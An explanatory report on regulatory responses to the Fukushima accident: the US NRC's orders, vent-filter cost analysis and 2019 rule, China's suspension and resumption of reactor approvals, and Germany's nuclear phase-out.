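The task force wanted the Commission to redefine adequate protection. It cited the NRC's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the agency had redefined the term to tighten security at plants. The NRC had known of no immediate threat to any plant, but the attacks had changed its view of what could happen. The task force argued that Fukushima had done the same for natural disasters. Borchardt, the head of the NRC's staff, proposed starting work on all the recommendations from this premise.

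### The orders of March 2012

The NRC issued three orders on 12 March 2012. The broadest required every plant to be able to cool its fuel and protect its containment even if every reactor on the site lost all alternating-current power and its normal heat sink at the same time. Under the order, operators would first use installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect portable pumps and generators kept on the site, and finally bring in enough outside help to continue indefinitely.

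The industry responded with a program called FLEX. Each site keeps one more set of portable equipment than it has reactors, so a two-reactor plant has three sets. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, can deliver more within 24 hours. FLEX was quicker and cheaper than the concrete structures that France chose, and it works whatever the cause of the blackout. Its weakness is that people must drag hoses and cables across a wrecked site, as the workers at Fukushima had to.

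The second order required the 31 reactors with Mark I or similar Mark II containments, at 20 sites, to have reliable "hardened" vents, which are pipes strong enough to carry high-pressure gas out of the containment. The third order required gauges that show the water level in the spent-fuel pools from a safe distance. Nobody could see into the pools at Fukushima during the first days, and officials wrongly feared that the Unit 4 pool had run dry.

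The Commission treated the portable equipment and the vents as matters of adequate protection, so it did not weigh their cost. The gauges were harder to justify on that ground, so the Commission exempted the order requiring them from the backfit rule. The rule did not stop the commissioners from requiring measures they agreed were sensible.

### Higher floods, same design basis

The task force had recommended that owners re-evaluate their earthquake and flood hazards and upgrade their plants where necessary. The NRC required only the re-evaluation. On the same day as the three orders, it sent every owner a formal request for information, which required them to inspect their existing protection, recalculate the hazards with current methods, and report the results. The NRC would then decide plant by plant whether to require any changes.

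Bloomberg reporters reviewed the correspondence in 2019 and found that 54 plants, about nine in ten, faced a greater flood risk than they were designed for. Local downpours were the most common problem. Most owners adapted their FLEX plans to the new figures, for example by moving a connection point or storing a pump higher up. The NRC generally treated the new floods as beyond-design-basis events, so the design basis did not change.

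This approach is defensible because a short, heavy downpour that puts some water against a door is much less dangerous than a 14-metre wave, and a plant can often deal with it by closing the door. But the approach also let the regulator decide whether a plant had to be protected against a flood that the plant's own owner had calculated.

### What a filter was worth

The proposal to put filters on the vents shows how the cost test works in practice. A vent lets gas out of the containment before the pressure bursts it. If the core has already melted, the gas is radioactive. In a Mark I or Mark II reactor, the gas usually bubbles through a large pool of water first, which removes some of the radioactive material. An external filter would remove much of the rest. The staff had until November 2012 to say whether the 31 reactors should have a filter.

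The NRC's *Evaluation of Options* sets out the calculation. The staff assumed that each reactor would have an accident in which the vent mattered once in 50,000 years of operation. They simulated the releases and added up the doses to everyone within 50 miles. Weighted by the accident's likelihood, the total was 10.2 rem (a unit of radiation dose) per reactor per year with the vents already ordered and 2.0 rem with a filter, a reduction of 8.2 rem. The NRC valued each rem avoided at $2,000, which gives $16,400 a year. Over the 25 years left on an average licence, with future benefits discounted at 3% a year, that comes to about $290,000.

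The staff did the same for workers' doses and for damage on and off the site. They also assessed a cheaper option, an unfiltered vent that would keep working after the core had melted.

| Thousands of dollars per reactor | Stronger vent, no filter | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public radiation doses avoided | 150 | 290 |
| Workers' doses avoided | 11 | 19 |
| Damage avoided off the site | 348 | 600 |
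| Damage avoided on the site | 268 | 430 |
| **Total benefit** | **777** | **1,339** |
| Installation | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Upkeep | none | 1,100 |
| NRC's own work | 27 | 27 |
| **Total cost** | **2,027** | **16,127** |
| **Net result** | **−1,250** | **−14,788** |

(The staff printed the last figure as −14,778 because of an addition error.) Both options cost more than their benefits were worth, but the filter's net loss was far larger, with about eight cents in benefits for each dollar spent.

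The result depends heavily on the assumed accident frequency of one in 50,000 years of reactor operation. The filter would break even if accidents were twelve times as likely, or about one in 4,200 years. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 14,500 years, and five cores had melted in three accidents. That is one melted core in 2,900 years, which is above the break-even frequency, or one accident in 4,800 years, which is slightly below it. The count is crude, since Chernobyl was a very different reactor and American plants had changed since Three Mile Island, but it suggests that one in 50,000 was optimistic.

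The result also depends on how much radioactive material the pool of water catches. In the staff's most pessimistic simulation, the pool and the sprays caught little of it, and the accident cost $33 billion. If that simulation is used for offsite damage and public doses, the benefit of a filter rises to almost $15 million, just short of its cost. The staff were then considering valuing each rem of avoided radiation dose at $4,000 instead of $2,000, which in this case would make the benefit exceed the cost. The NRC has since adopted a value of more than $5,000. But the staff acknowledged that some people thought a filter would cost two or three times the staff's estimate.

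The NRC staff recommended filters even though they conceded that the measurable benefits alone did not justify the expense. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* puts the cost for all 31 reactors at $520 million to $670 million and the best estimate of the measurable benefit at $42 million to $87 million. The staff argued that other benefits justified the expense, such as one more independent barrier, easier emergency planning and protection against errors in their own estimates. They did not put a dollar value on these benefits, which would have had to be worth between $430 million and $630 million to cover the difference.

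The industry's case is strongest here, because a cost test means little if the staff can close a gap of half a billion dollars with benefits they have not measured. The industry and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred to set a target for containing radioactive material and let each owner choose how to meet it. *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (Kearney, 2013) reports that the staff thought this would work but take too long. There was also an engineering argument. If molten fuel burns through the containment, gas escapes without passing through the vent, so a filter there does nothing. Pumping water onto the molten fuel can prevent the burn-through.

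On 19 March 2013 the Commission chose the stronger vent without a filter, and the staff issued the new order on 6 June (NRC 2013). The Commission sent filtering to a separate rulemaking, with a final rule due by March 2017. Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group, complained in its press release *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation for filtered vent* (2013) that the majority had disregarded the agency's own staff's recommendation. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, welcomed the outcome, and Senator Barbara Boxer criticised it.

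The stronger vent had also failed the test on the staff's best estimate, by $1.25 million per reactor. The Commission imposed it anyway, so it too was willing, within limits, to count benefits that the staff had not priced.

The NRC never issued the rule on filtering. Beyond Nuclear (2014) complained that by December 2014 the staff no longer thought it necessary, and in August 2015 the Commission stopped the work. The vote was three to one, with Jeff Baran dissenting, according to a press release from Senator Edward Markey, reprinted as TMIA's *Markey* (2015). Markey objected that the NRC would not even put the question out for public comment. Japan had made filters a condition for restarting reactors of this kind. Two days before the American vote, the French company Areva announced the delivery of its fourteenth filter system, to a Japanese plant, according to Enformable's *A Fukushima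 Lesson Unlearned* (2015). Most reactors in the EU stress tests already had filtered vents.

Owners of the 31 American reactors met the 2013 order mainly by arranging to pump water into the containment after a meltdown, so that the gas would still pass through the pool. Adding water deals with the engineering argument against relying on a filter, but it does not help if the pool works as badly as in the staff's pessimistic case.

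### The fate of the first recommendation

The recommendation to replace the patchwork lasted less than three years. In July 2011, Ostendorff had asked the task force whether its proposed rules and orders would change if the Commission rejected the new framework, and it said they would. The task force had designed the framework as the rationale for its other proposals. The framework would have created a permanent category of requirements for events beyond the design basis, so the NRC would not have to argue about adequate protection again after each accident.

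Ostendorff drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that rewriting the framework would take years and delay improvements that plants could make soon. The Commission agreed to consider the rewrite separately and asked the staff for options within 18 months. The staff proposed a milder version in December 2013, and in May 2014 the Commission rejected the new category and closed the recommendation.

He was probably right about the order of work, since plants received the portable equipment without a new framework. But the Commission never returned to the framework in the form the task force wanted. Each later measure had to pass the old tests separately, and the filters and much of the 2019 rule failed.

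### Did licensing pause?

Licensing did not pause for the accident. The clearest case is Vermont Yankee, a reactor with a Mark I containment that had applied to run for another 20 years. The Commission cleared the renewal on 10 March 2011, the day before the earthquake. The staff issued the licence on 21 March, while crews in Japan were still spraying water into the fuel pools. The NRC renewed several more licences that year, including one in July for Hope Creek in New Jersey, another Mark I plant. (Vermont Yankee closed at the end of 2014 because it was losing money.)

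The United States also kept licensing new reactors. Borchardt's October 2011 paper listed reviews of new reactor licences among the work that staff did not intend to delay because of Fukushima. On 9 February 2012 the Commission voted four to one to license two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the first it had cleared for construction since 1978. On 30 March it approved two more at the Summer plant in South Carolina by the same margin.

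Jaczko cast the dissenting vote both times because he wanted a binding condition that the owners would make the Fukushima improvements before starting up the reactors. He did not object to the reactors themselves, but he would not license Vogtle as if the accident had never happened. The majority replied that the NRC could impose new requirements on Vogtle later, as on any other plant. The NRC did so on 12 March 2012, 32 days after the Vogtle vote, when its order on portable equipment included the new reactors there. The Summer licence included a condition on coping with a loss of power after an extreme natural event, but Jaczko thought this covered too few of the lessons from Fukushima.

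The NRC issued no final licences for new reactors and no renewals between August 2012 and August 2014, but the reason was nuclear waste, not Fukushima. In June 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the NRC's rule on the long-term storage of spent fuel, on which every reactor licence relied. The court found that the agency had not properly studied what would happen if the country never built a permanent repository. On 7 August the Commission suspended final licensing decisions until it had a new rule.

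Reviews continued during the suspension. An NRC index entry from December 2012 records instructions for holding hearings on new reactors while the waste rule was pending. NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2013) shows that all five commissioners approved a draft of the rule on 5 August 2013. The commission adopted the final version and lifted the suspension on 26 August 2014. The United States therefore froze final licences for two years soon after Fukushima, but it did so because of a court ruling on paperwork rather than the meltdown of three reactors.

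### What it cost and when it was done

The industry says it spent about $4 billion on the Fukushima requirements, or roughly $40 million per reactor. That is near the bottom of the range the European Commission estimated for EU plants, as one would expect from a programme of portable equipment.

Most plants had the equipment in place by the end of 2016, the year Jaczko had set for finishing everything. The stronger vents took until 2018 and 2019. By then the NRC had also closed most of the recommendations it had set aside for longer study, including those on hydrogen control and vents for other types of containment, which its staff addressed in *Closure of Tier 3 Recommendations 5.2 and 6*.

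### The rule of 2019

Orders bind only the companies that receive them, so the NRC needed a regulation to make the requirements permanent and apply them to future plants. The staff proposed one in April 2015. In August the Commission removed a requirement for guidelines on managing a melting core because it had not passed the backfit test. The industry promised to keep its guidelines up to date voluntarily, although the task force had warned against substituting voluntary measures for rules.

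McCree (2016) sent the Commission a finished text, *Draft Final Rule—Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, in December of that year. The commissioners approved it by three to two on 24 January 2019, after heavy cuts. Svinicki, by then chairman, voted for it with Annie Caputo and David Wright, while Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. The NRC published the rule on 9 August as section 50.155 of its regulations.

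The final rule kept the core of the 2012 orders. Plants must maintain the equipment and procedures to cool their fuel and protect their containment after losing all power and their heat sink, and they must be able to measure the water in their fuel pools. Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), a law firm's summary, lists the requirements that the majority removed, which were for owners to use the new hazard studies, merge their emergency procedures into one system, run drills and follow a prescribed form of training. The majority said the staff had not properly applied the backfit rule to these items.

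The cut to the hazard studies matters most. If a plant was built for a 5-metre flood and its owner later calculated that the river could reach 7 metres, the staff's draft would have required the owner to show that the plan for using the portable pumps would work in the 7-metre flood. The final rule requires protecting the pumps only against the 5-metre one. Baran called the outcome "a complete U-turn for NRC", in a passage quoted by Beyond Nuclear. According to ExchangeMonitor, the Democratic senators Tom Carper and Sheldon Whitehouse asked the agency to explain its decision.

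The majority replied that the NRC was already reviewing the new flood and earthquake figures plant by plant and could order changes wherever it found a real problem, so a general rule would add paperwork to work that was nearly finished. This was largely true for the plants running in 2019, because most had already adapted their plans.

The American response was much weaker on future reassessments. Before Fukushima, Japan had no rule requiring owners to reassess natural hazards, and the American task force wanted a rule requiring reassessment every ten years. The NRC decided instead that its own staff would watch for new hazard information. The United States has no equivalent of the safety reviews the EU requires every ten years, so an owner can run a reactor for decades without having to redo the flood study.

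### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

The Fukushima rule is now part of a much larger revision. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the NRC to rewrite its regulations as a whole. The NRC must propose the new rules within nine months and issue final ones within eighteen, by November 2026. The order does not single out the Fukushima requirements, but parts of it would weaken the reasoning behind them.

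One instruction is to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. The $290,000 of public health benefit in the filter calculation depends on this assumption, because much of it comes from preventing small doses to the many people who return home after an accident. If the NRC counted doses below some threshold as harmless, most of this benefit would disappear. Higher permitted doses would also shrink the area people have to leave, which would reduce the estimated property damage. Any future safety measure subject to the cost test would then be less likely to pass.

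Even a complete repeal of section 50.155 would save existing plants little. Their owners have already bought the pumps and generators, so they would save only on upkeep and training.

The order also calls for strict limits on when the NRC may demand design changes once construction has begun. In 2012 the majority could argue to Jaczko that issuing a licence without Fukushima conditions did no harm, because the NRC could add requirements later. Under the new limits, a reactor would be harder to change after another accident, so the conditions Jaczko wanted in the licence would matter more than they did at Vogtle.

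## How China suspended and resumed reactor approvals

Premier Wen Jiabao and the State Council, China's cabinet, suspended approvals for new nuclear plants on 16 March 2011, five days after the Fukushima disaster began. No other major nuclear country did this, according to the Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima*. The American regulator, for example, kept issuing licences. China was running only 13 reactors at the time, but it was building about twice that number and planning many more.

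### What stopped and what carried on

A Chinese reactor needs a series of permits, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. The planning authorities first allow preparatory work at a site. The State Council then approves the project, which allows excavation to begin. Finally, the regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), approves the first structural concrete, which marks the official start of construction. The State Council suspended approvals for all projects, "including those in the preliminary stages of development" (quoted in Electricity Forum's *China freezes nuclear approval process*), so the freeze applied even to sites where excavation had not begun.

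The suspension also applied to four reactors that already had government approval and were due to start construction in 2011: Fuqing 4, 5 and 6 in Fujian province and Yangjiang 4 in Guangdong. A small gas-cooled demonstration reactor at Shidaowan in Shandong was ready for its first concrete but also had to wait, according to World Nuclear News' *China to develop coastal nuclear power plants*.

Operating reactors kept running. Xinhua's *China freezes nuke plants approvals* (2011) reported that the government declared all of them safe on the same day it ordered the safety checks. Work also continued on the reactors under construction. Sources put their number at 25, 26 or 28, probably because they disagree about which ones had properly begun. The State Council said that any of these projects that failed to meet "the most advanced standards" had to stop at once, according to Liu's *Approvals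 halted for new nuclear plants* (2011), but all of them passed.

Other agencies quickly followed the State Council. On 17 March the State Oceanic Administration stopped granting the sea-use permits that coastal plants need for cooling water and reclaimed land. Builders at the Tianwan plant had started their marine works two days earlier (Liu and Wang, 2011, *Marine areas off-limits for nuke power stations*). The environment ministry told companies to stress-test existing and planned plants, according to Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011). A state-owned construction company shelved a share offering it had planned for early 2011. The Hong Kong utility CLP had agreed in 2010 to buy 17% of the Yangjiang plant, but the safety review delayed the deal, and CLP lost it in 2013. It bought the stake only after a new tender in 2016.

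### The review, and a refusal in February

The government would not approve projects again until it had inspected every nuclear facility, tightened the approval process, adopted a national nuclear safety plan and revised its long-term plan for nuclear power. It gave no date, but the industry knew what had to happen before the freeze ended.

*Chinese safety checks* (2011) reported that the inspectors had finished an initial survey of the operating plants by August 2011. They had covered the construction sites by October. The whole inspection took more than nine months and covered eleven subjects, including flooding, earthquakes, loss of power and emergency planning. By the end of 2011 the NNSA had sent the State Council an inspection report and a draft safety plan.

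On 8 February 2012 the State Council approved neither document and asked for changes. The Belfer Center called this a surprise, since the inspectors had found no major breaches of the rules. World Nuclear News described the meeting more mildly, saying the council heard an interim report and arranged further checks and repairs. The freeze is commonly described as lasting about a year, but it had already lasted roughly that long by this meeting and continued for another eight and a half months.

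The State Council approved revised versions in principle in mid-2012, and the NNSA published them for public comment that June. *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*, by Li, Portner and Xu, summarises the findings that operating reactors "basically" met Chinese law and the latest international standards, but that some needed better protection against floods and better procedures for severe accidents. All of China's reactors were on the coast, but the country had a "relatively weak foundation" in assessing tsunamis, according to the statement quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear approvals get closer in China*.

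The plan gave operators deadlines for the repairs.

- By the end of 2012 they had to waterproof openings and cable routes and provide mobile pumps and generators to cool the fuel in a blackout.
- By the end of 2013 they had to recalculate earthquake and tsunami risks, adopt severe-accident guidelines, deal with hydrogen and plan for accidents at several reactors at once.
- By 2015 they had to estimate the probability of accidents caused by external events.

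The first two groups of tasks closely resemble the European and American lists, but the proposed spending was higher. The safety plan suggested spending about 80 billion yuan ($13 billion) by 2015 on 41 reactors in operation or under construction, or more than $300 million per reactor. That is above the top of the European Commission's range and about eight times what American owners say they spent. The true figure for reactors was probably lower, because the plan also covered research reactors, fuel facilities and radioactive pollution. Actual spending may also have differed from the plan.

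On 24 October 2012 the State Council adopted a nuclear safety plan and a nuclear development plan, both running to 2020, and lifted the freeze. Wen promised that China would "steadily return to normal construction".

### Nineteen months, or eleven years

The length of the freeze depends on what counts as its end, and on no reasonable measure was it about a year.

| What marks the end | Date | Time since 16 March 2011 |
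|---|---|---|
| State Council lifts the freeze | 24 October 2012 | 19 months |
| Construction of a reactor begins | 17 November 2012 | 20 months |
| Government approves a wholly new project | Early 2015, or 2019 on a stricter definition | Almost 4 years, or about 8 |
| Approvals return to the earlier rate | 2022 | About 11 years |

Construction of two reactors, Fuqing 4 and Yangjiang 4, started in November 2012. (The World Nuclear Association's text dates the Fuqing 4 start a month or two earlier than its table does.) Both were among the four approved reactors that the State Council had stopped, so they needed only the regulator's permission to proceed. No reactor construction had started in China since 31 December 2010, a gap of nearly 23 months.

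The government did not approve any new reactors immediately after lifting the freeze. In December 2014, more than two years later, World Nuclear News still described it as "set to resume" approvals. The first new approval seems to have been for Hongyanhe 5 and 6 in Liaoning province. Reports of that approval appeared in September 2014 and February 2015, and construction began in March 2015. The project extended an existing plant, and the regulator had already approved it in September 2010.

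A stricter definition counts only commercial plants on sites without reactors as wholly new projects. Builders broke ground on two in late 2019, at Zhangzhou in Fujian and Taipingling in Guangdong. Jia (2026), in the China Youth Daily article *“十五五”开局 核电发展“迈大步”*, also gives 2019 as the year approvals restarted. That date leaves out the reactors approved in 2015, but it fits the industry's experience of a second long lull.

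The construction record shows both lulls. The counts below come from the start dates in the World Nuclear Association's tables.

| Years | Reactors begun | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 2011 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012–2015 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 2016–2018 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 2019–2023 | 24 | 4.8 |
| 2024–2025 | 17 | 8.5 |

If China approved reactors before the accident at about the rate it started building them, it approved nine or ten a year. After the accident, the State Council first approved ten reactors in a single year in 2022. Construction starts took longer to recover and did not reach nine in a year until 2025.

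For several years, the public could hardly have noticed the slowdown in approvals. The number of operating reactors grew from 13 in March 2011 to 35 at the end of 2016, because builders finished 22 reactors they had started before 2011. New reactors became scarce once those projects ran out. Eight joined the grid in 2015, but only one did in 2023.

### The conditions of restart

In October 2012, the State Council limited approvals to a "small number" of new projects a year until 2015, all on the coast and with designs that met Generation III standards. *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (Lan, 2012) reports that before the accident, some officials had talked of as many as 40 projects between 2011 and 2015, and at least seven inland provinces had applied to host plants.

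Most reactors at that time were Generation II designs, which generally need electricity to keep the fuel cool after a shutdown. Fukushima was a strong reason to adopt Generation III designs, which have stronger protection against a meltdown and in some cases can cool themselves without outside power. The American AP1000, for example, relies mainly on passive systems rather than powered pumps. The Chinese Hualong One, which came later, combines powered systems with passive ones that can run for 72 hours on stored water and their own batteries.

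The condition ended plans to build more of China's standard reactor, the CPR-1000, an improved version of a French Generation II design. Companies were planning more than 50 others, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*, but the government approved no more of them. The Hualong One, a safer design, needs about 50% more steel and concrete than the CPR-1000 and costs about 31% more.

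But the condition did not apply to reactors the government had already approved, so Fuqing 4 and Yangjiang 4 went ahead as CPR-1000s. Yurman (2012), in *China restarts approvals of new nuclear reactor construction projects*, calculated that only six of the 26 reactors then under construction had the newer designs, so China would be running 35 older ones by 2020. Officials also interpreted "Generation III" generously at first. Between 2013 and 2016, builders started six ACPR-1000s, an upgraded version of the CPR-1000.

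Some of these ideas predated the accident. In January 2011, two months before it, the State Council's research office had recommended limiting the number of Generation II reactors, giving priority to Generation III and restraining the pace of construction. It worried that suppliers could not maintain quality and that the regulator had too few staff. The accident gave that advice much more weight.

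### The 2020 targets

Chinese targets count the gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity in operation, and one large reactor provides about one gigawatt.

| Figure for 2020 | Capacity in operation |
|---|---|
| Official target set in 2007 | 40 GW |
| Research office's proposed limit, January 2011 | 70 GW |
| Revised target expected before the accident | 70–80 GW |
| Target adopted after the accident | 58 GW |
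| Actual capacity at the end of 2020 | About 48 GW net, or 51 GW gross |

(Net capacity leaves out the electricity a plant uses itself, while official targets generally include it.)

After Fukushima, China raised its target from 40 to 58 GW, but the new target was more than a fifth below what had been expected. The comparison with expectations is more informative, because the 2007 target was already out of date. Li and colleagues noted that China had been on course to reach 40 GW by 2015. As late as September 2011, 60 to 70 GW still seemed possible, according to *China's pause for thought* (2011).

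China also missed the lower target of 58 GW. Al Bayan's *الصين*, relaying a Bloomberg report, blames the approval freeze, but that explanation is incomplete because the government already knew how long the freeze had lasted when it set the target. The small number of construction starts after the freeze matters more. Even if every reactor begun by the end of 2015 had been running by the end of 2020, China would have had about 52 GW net. To reach 58 GW, it had to start more reactors in 2013 and 2014, when builders started only three.

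### What else slowed the restart

Projects using new reactor designs fell behind schedule. Builders began the world's first AP1000, Sanmen 1, in April 2009 and expected it to take 68 months, but it took 110. The main problem was the American-made coolant pumps, which worked well in normal operation but did not keep turning long enough after a loss of power to support the passive cooling. The manufacturer had to modify them, and other projects waited for the result. Builders had planned to pour concrete in 2015 for the CAP1400, a larger Chinese reactor based on the AP1000, but started only in 2019. The French-designed reactors at Taishan were also years late.

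China's response to Fukushima made the pump problem more serious, although the accident did not cause it. Because the State Council allowed only Generation III designs, the restart depended on reactors that nobody had yet finished building. China could have continued with the CPR-1000, which its companies knew how to build in about five years. The first AP1000s and the first Taishan reactor started up in 2018, and regular approvals resumed the following year. This timing is consistent with officials having waited for those reactors, but does not prove that they did.

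Demand for electricity was also weak. WNTI's *China Country Review* (2025) shows growth in consumption falling to about 1% in 2015, against 5% or more in most other years. The owner of Hongyanhe 4, in the north-east, suspended fuel loading for several months and planned to delay full commercial operation until 2017 because of low demand, though the reactor entered service in September 2016. The government also cancelled or postponed about 150 GW of coal projects in its plan for 2016 to 2020, which suggests a general surplus of power stations rather than fear of nuclear ones in particular.

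Fukushima clearly caused the gap in approvals in 2011 and 2012, and the government's cautious conditions explain much of the slow pace until 2015. The lull from 2016 to 2018 had more to do with unfinished reactor designs and weak demand. By then the government wanted to build faster and planned six to eight approvals a year.

### Approvals since 2019

According to Jia, the State Council approved four reactors in 2019, four in 2020 and five in 2021. Approvals then rose beyond the "small number" of 2012, to ten a year in 2022 and 2023, eleven in 2024 and ten in 2025. The World Nuclear Association counts 35 approvals for 2019 to 2023, two more than Jia.

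On 31 July 2026 the State Council approved eight more reactors. Six are Hualong Ones, at Jinqimen, Taipingling and Zhuanghe, and two are CAP1400s (now called Guohe One), at Laiyang (World Nuclear News, *China approves construction of eight more reactors*, 2026). Ministers again asked for the world's highest safety standards (Global Times, *China approves 4 new nuclear power projects*). All eight are in coastal provinces and use third-generation designs (China Economic Review, *China approves eight new nuclear reactors*, 2026). Both of those 2012 conditions were therefore still in effect almost fourteen years later.

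In August 2026 China had 63.98 GW of nuclear capacity in operation and had just passed France to rank second behind the United States, according to IntelliNews' *China expands nuclear build as capacity overtakes France*. The government wants 110 GW by 2030. It missed its 2025 target of 70 GW, reaching about 62 GW, partly because few reactors had started construction a decade earlier.

The 2030 target also looks difficult. Zheng (2026), in *China's nuclear power capacity ranks 1st globally*, put operating capacity at 63.69 GW in April, and the American Nuclear Society's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* reported 36 reactors under construction in May, totaling 38.9 GW. Operating reactors and those under construction therefore come to about 103 GW. Recent Chinese reactors have mostly taken five years or more to build, so few begun after May 2026 will be ready by the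 end of 2030. China will probably fall short again unless its companies build faster. The State Council has approved dozens of reactors since 2022, so the number of approvals is not the constraint this time.

### A regulator inside a ministry

Regulatory reform was the weakest part of China's response. In January 2011, the State Council's research office had recommended moving the NNSA out of the environment ministry and making it an independent body with its own authority. It also recommended that the agency's staff, then about 1,000, more than quadruple by 2020. In the 2012 safety plan, the government promised a stronger and more independent regulator, and Li and colleagues called for a separate commission with its own budget and staff.

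In 2026, the NNSA is still part of the environment ministry, and its head ranks as a vice minister. China has passed some of the promised laws, but slowly. The 2012 plan called for an Atomic Energy Law as soon as possible, and China adopted one in September 2025. An international review in July 2025 found significant progress in nuclear regulation and warned that staffing must keep up with the industry's growth.

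China's safety record gives the government some defence, since none of the country's power reactors has had an incident above level 2 on the seven-level international scale. But accidents are so rare that a good record is weak evidence of a good regulator. Japan's record also looked good until 2011, despite its weak regulator.

### The inland sites

In October 2012 the State Council ruled out three inland sites for the rest of that five-year plan: Taohuajiang in Hunan, Xianning in Hubei and Pengze in Jiangxi. Companies had expected to start building there before 2015, and each site had room for four AP1000s. In April 2011 Xiao Xinjian, an expert at a government energy institute, had predicted that the freeze would have little effect on coastal plants, because China might build more reactors inland.

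A tsunami cannot reach Hunan, so the restriction on inland plants makes more sense as a response to the consequences of the Fukushima accident than to its cause. Contaminated water from an inland plant would enter a river that people downstream might depend on, and droughts could leave a plant and its neighbours competing for water. The World Nuclear Association gives these concerns as the reason for the delay. Yurman gave a more practical reason, the difficulty of moving reactor vessels and other huge components overland. Supporters of inland plants replied that most of the world's reactors are inland, about 60% according to a Chinese industry official in 2011.

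The restriction on inland plants was supposed to last until 2015. The government never openly made it permanent, but in practice it has halted new approvals inland. A 2014 energy strategy called for feasibility studies of inland plants, and the 2016 five-year plan for "active preparatory work", but neither led to an approval. *China is building half of the world’s new nuclear power* (Bernardi and Huang, 2024) described the inland moratorium as still in place in August 2024. The power-system plan issued in the summer of 2026, as reported in Yicai's *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划：积极安全有序发展核电* (2026), mentions only where and when to build coastal nuclear bases. Companies still list Xianning, Pengze and Taohuajiang among their future projects, but no inland power reactor has approval.

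## Why some governments resumed and others closed reactors

Germany reviewed its reactors after Fukushima, as other countries did, and the engineers found them better protected than the Japanese plant. The government still closed eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011 and set closing dates for the other nine. Switzerland, Belgium and Taiwan also decided to phase out nuclear power, but more slowly. Most other countries with reactors continued to use nuclear power.

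### Germany's two commissions

Germany first decided to leave nuclear power in 2000, when a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a phase-out with the utilities. Parliament made it law in 2002. The law banned new plants and limited each existing one to a quota of electricity equivalent to about 32 years of operation. Angela Merkel's centre-right government kept the ban, but in late 2010 it extended the lives of seven reactors by eight years and the other ten by 14. Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka (2013) calculate in *Climate policies after Fukushima* that this added 196 reactor-years to the 67 that remained. In a poll for the environment ministry, 63% of Germans opposed the extension and 25% supported it.

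On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, the government suspended the extension and took the seven oldest reactors off line, both for three months, in what became known as the moratorium. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was already off the grid, according to *After Fukushima*, an account by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. The government then asked two very different groups for advice.

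Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, an expert panel that advises the environment ministry, had two months to examine all 17 reactors. The operators carried out the reviews and the panel assessed their results, according to BMUV (2012), a ministry report. The Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants* summarises the findings, which the panel presented on 17 May. German designs allowed for a one-in-10,000-year earthquake and a one-in-100,000-year flood, while Fukushima's design was inadequate for a tsunami expected about once in 1,000 years. Every German plant also had at least one more secure grid supply than Fukushima and more emergency generators, at least two of which were protected against external events.

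The panel gave the government no simple reason to close the oldest reactors. Owners had fitted some of them with separate emergency systems, so a few old plants scored very well. The older plants had weaker protection against aircraft crashes, but the Fukushima accident provided no new information about that risk. Umweltbundesamt's *RSK-Bericht zur Überprüfung der Kernkraftwerke vorgelegt* notes that the panel's report made no specific recommendation on permanently closing the seven oldest plants.

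The panel also admitted that it had lacked the time to derive its criteria from scientific analysis and had mostly postulated them, so its report fell short of certifying that the reactors were safe. But Germany's report for the EU stress tests reached a similarly favourable conclusion later, when the closures were already law.

The second group was the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, which worked from 4 April to 28 May. Its 17 members included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, a trade union leader and the long-time head of the chemical company BASF. The commission wrote in *Germany's energy transition* (2011) that Fukushima had changed how people saw the dangers of nuclear energy, but not the dangers themselves.

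Members disagreed about how to judge a very unlikely catastrophe. The usual method multiplies the damage by its probability, so an accident that costs €1 trillion and happens once in a million years counts the same as a certain loss of €1 million every year. Some members rejected this calculation for nuclear power, arguing that nobody can put a limit on the worst damage and nobody has the right to impose it on others. Other members accepted the comparison of risks but thought that renewable energy and greater efficiency carried less risk in Germany. Both groups therefore recommended closing reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace them, and they thought this was possible within ten years. They wanted the eight reactors already offline to stay off, since the country was managing without them.

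The argument let members agree on an exit without settling the ethical dispute. But for the members who compared risks, whether it held depended on what replaced the reactors, and coal then supplied more than two-fifths of German electricity. Skea and colleagues found that in 2011 renewables replaced 60% of the lost output and lower net exports accounted for the rest, while generation from fossil fuels fell slightly. However, without the closures, the new wind and solar power could have displaced coal. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants ran more.

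Merkel accepted the recommendation at once. World Nuclear News' *Last decade of German nuclear power* called the result a "reborn phase-out". By then the public was mostly arguing about how fast to close the reactors. More than 100,000 people had marched in 20 cities on 28 May to demand a quicker exit, according to DW's *No delay* (2011). On 30 June more than 80% of members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted for the law, and the Left Party opposed it only because it wanted to go further. The law took effect on 6 August. The government kept the last three reactors running to supply power over the winter, so they closed three and a half months late, on 15 April 2023, according to the federal portal's page *Nuclear facilities*.

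The closures had little to do with proven defects, as the courts later confirmed. In 2013 judges ruled that the moratorium order for the two reactors at Biblis had been unlawful, partly because the authorities had not shown the kind of danger the law required. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out.

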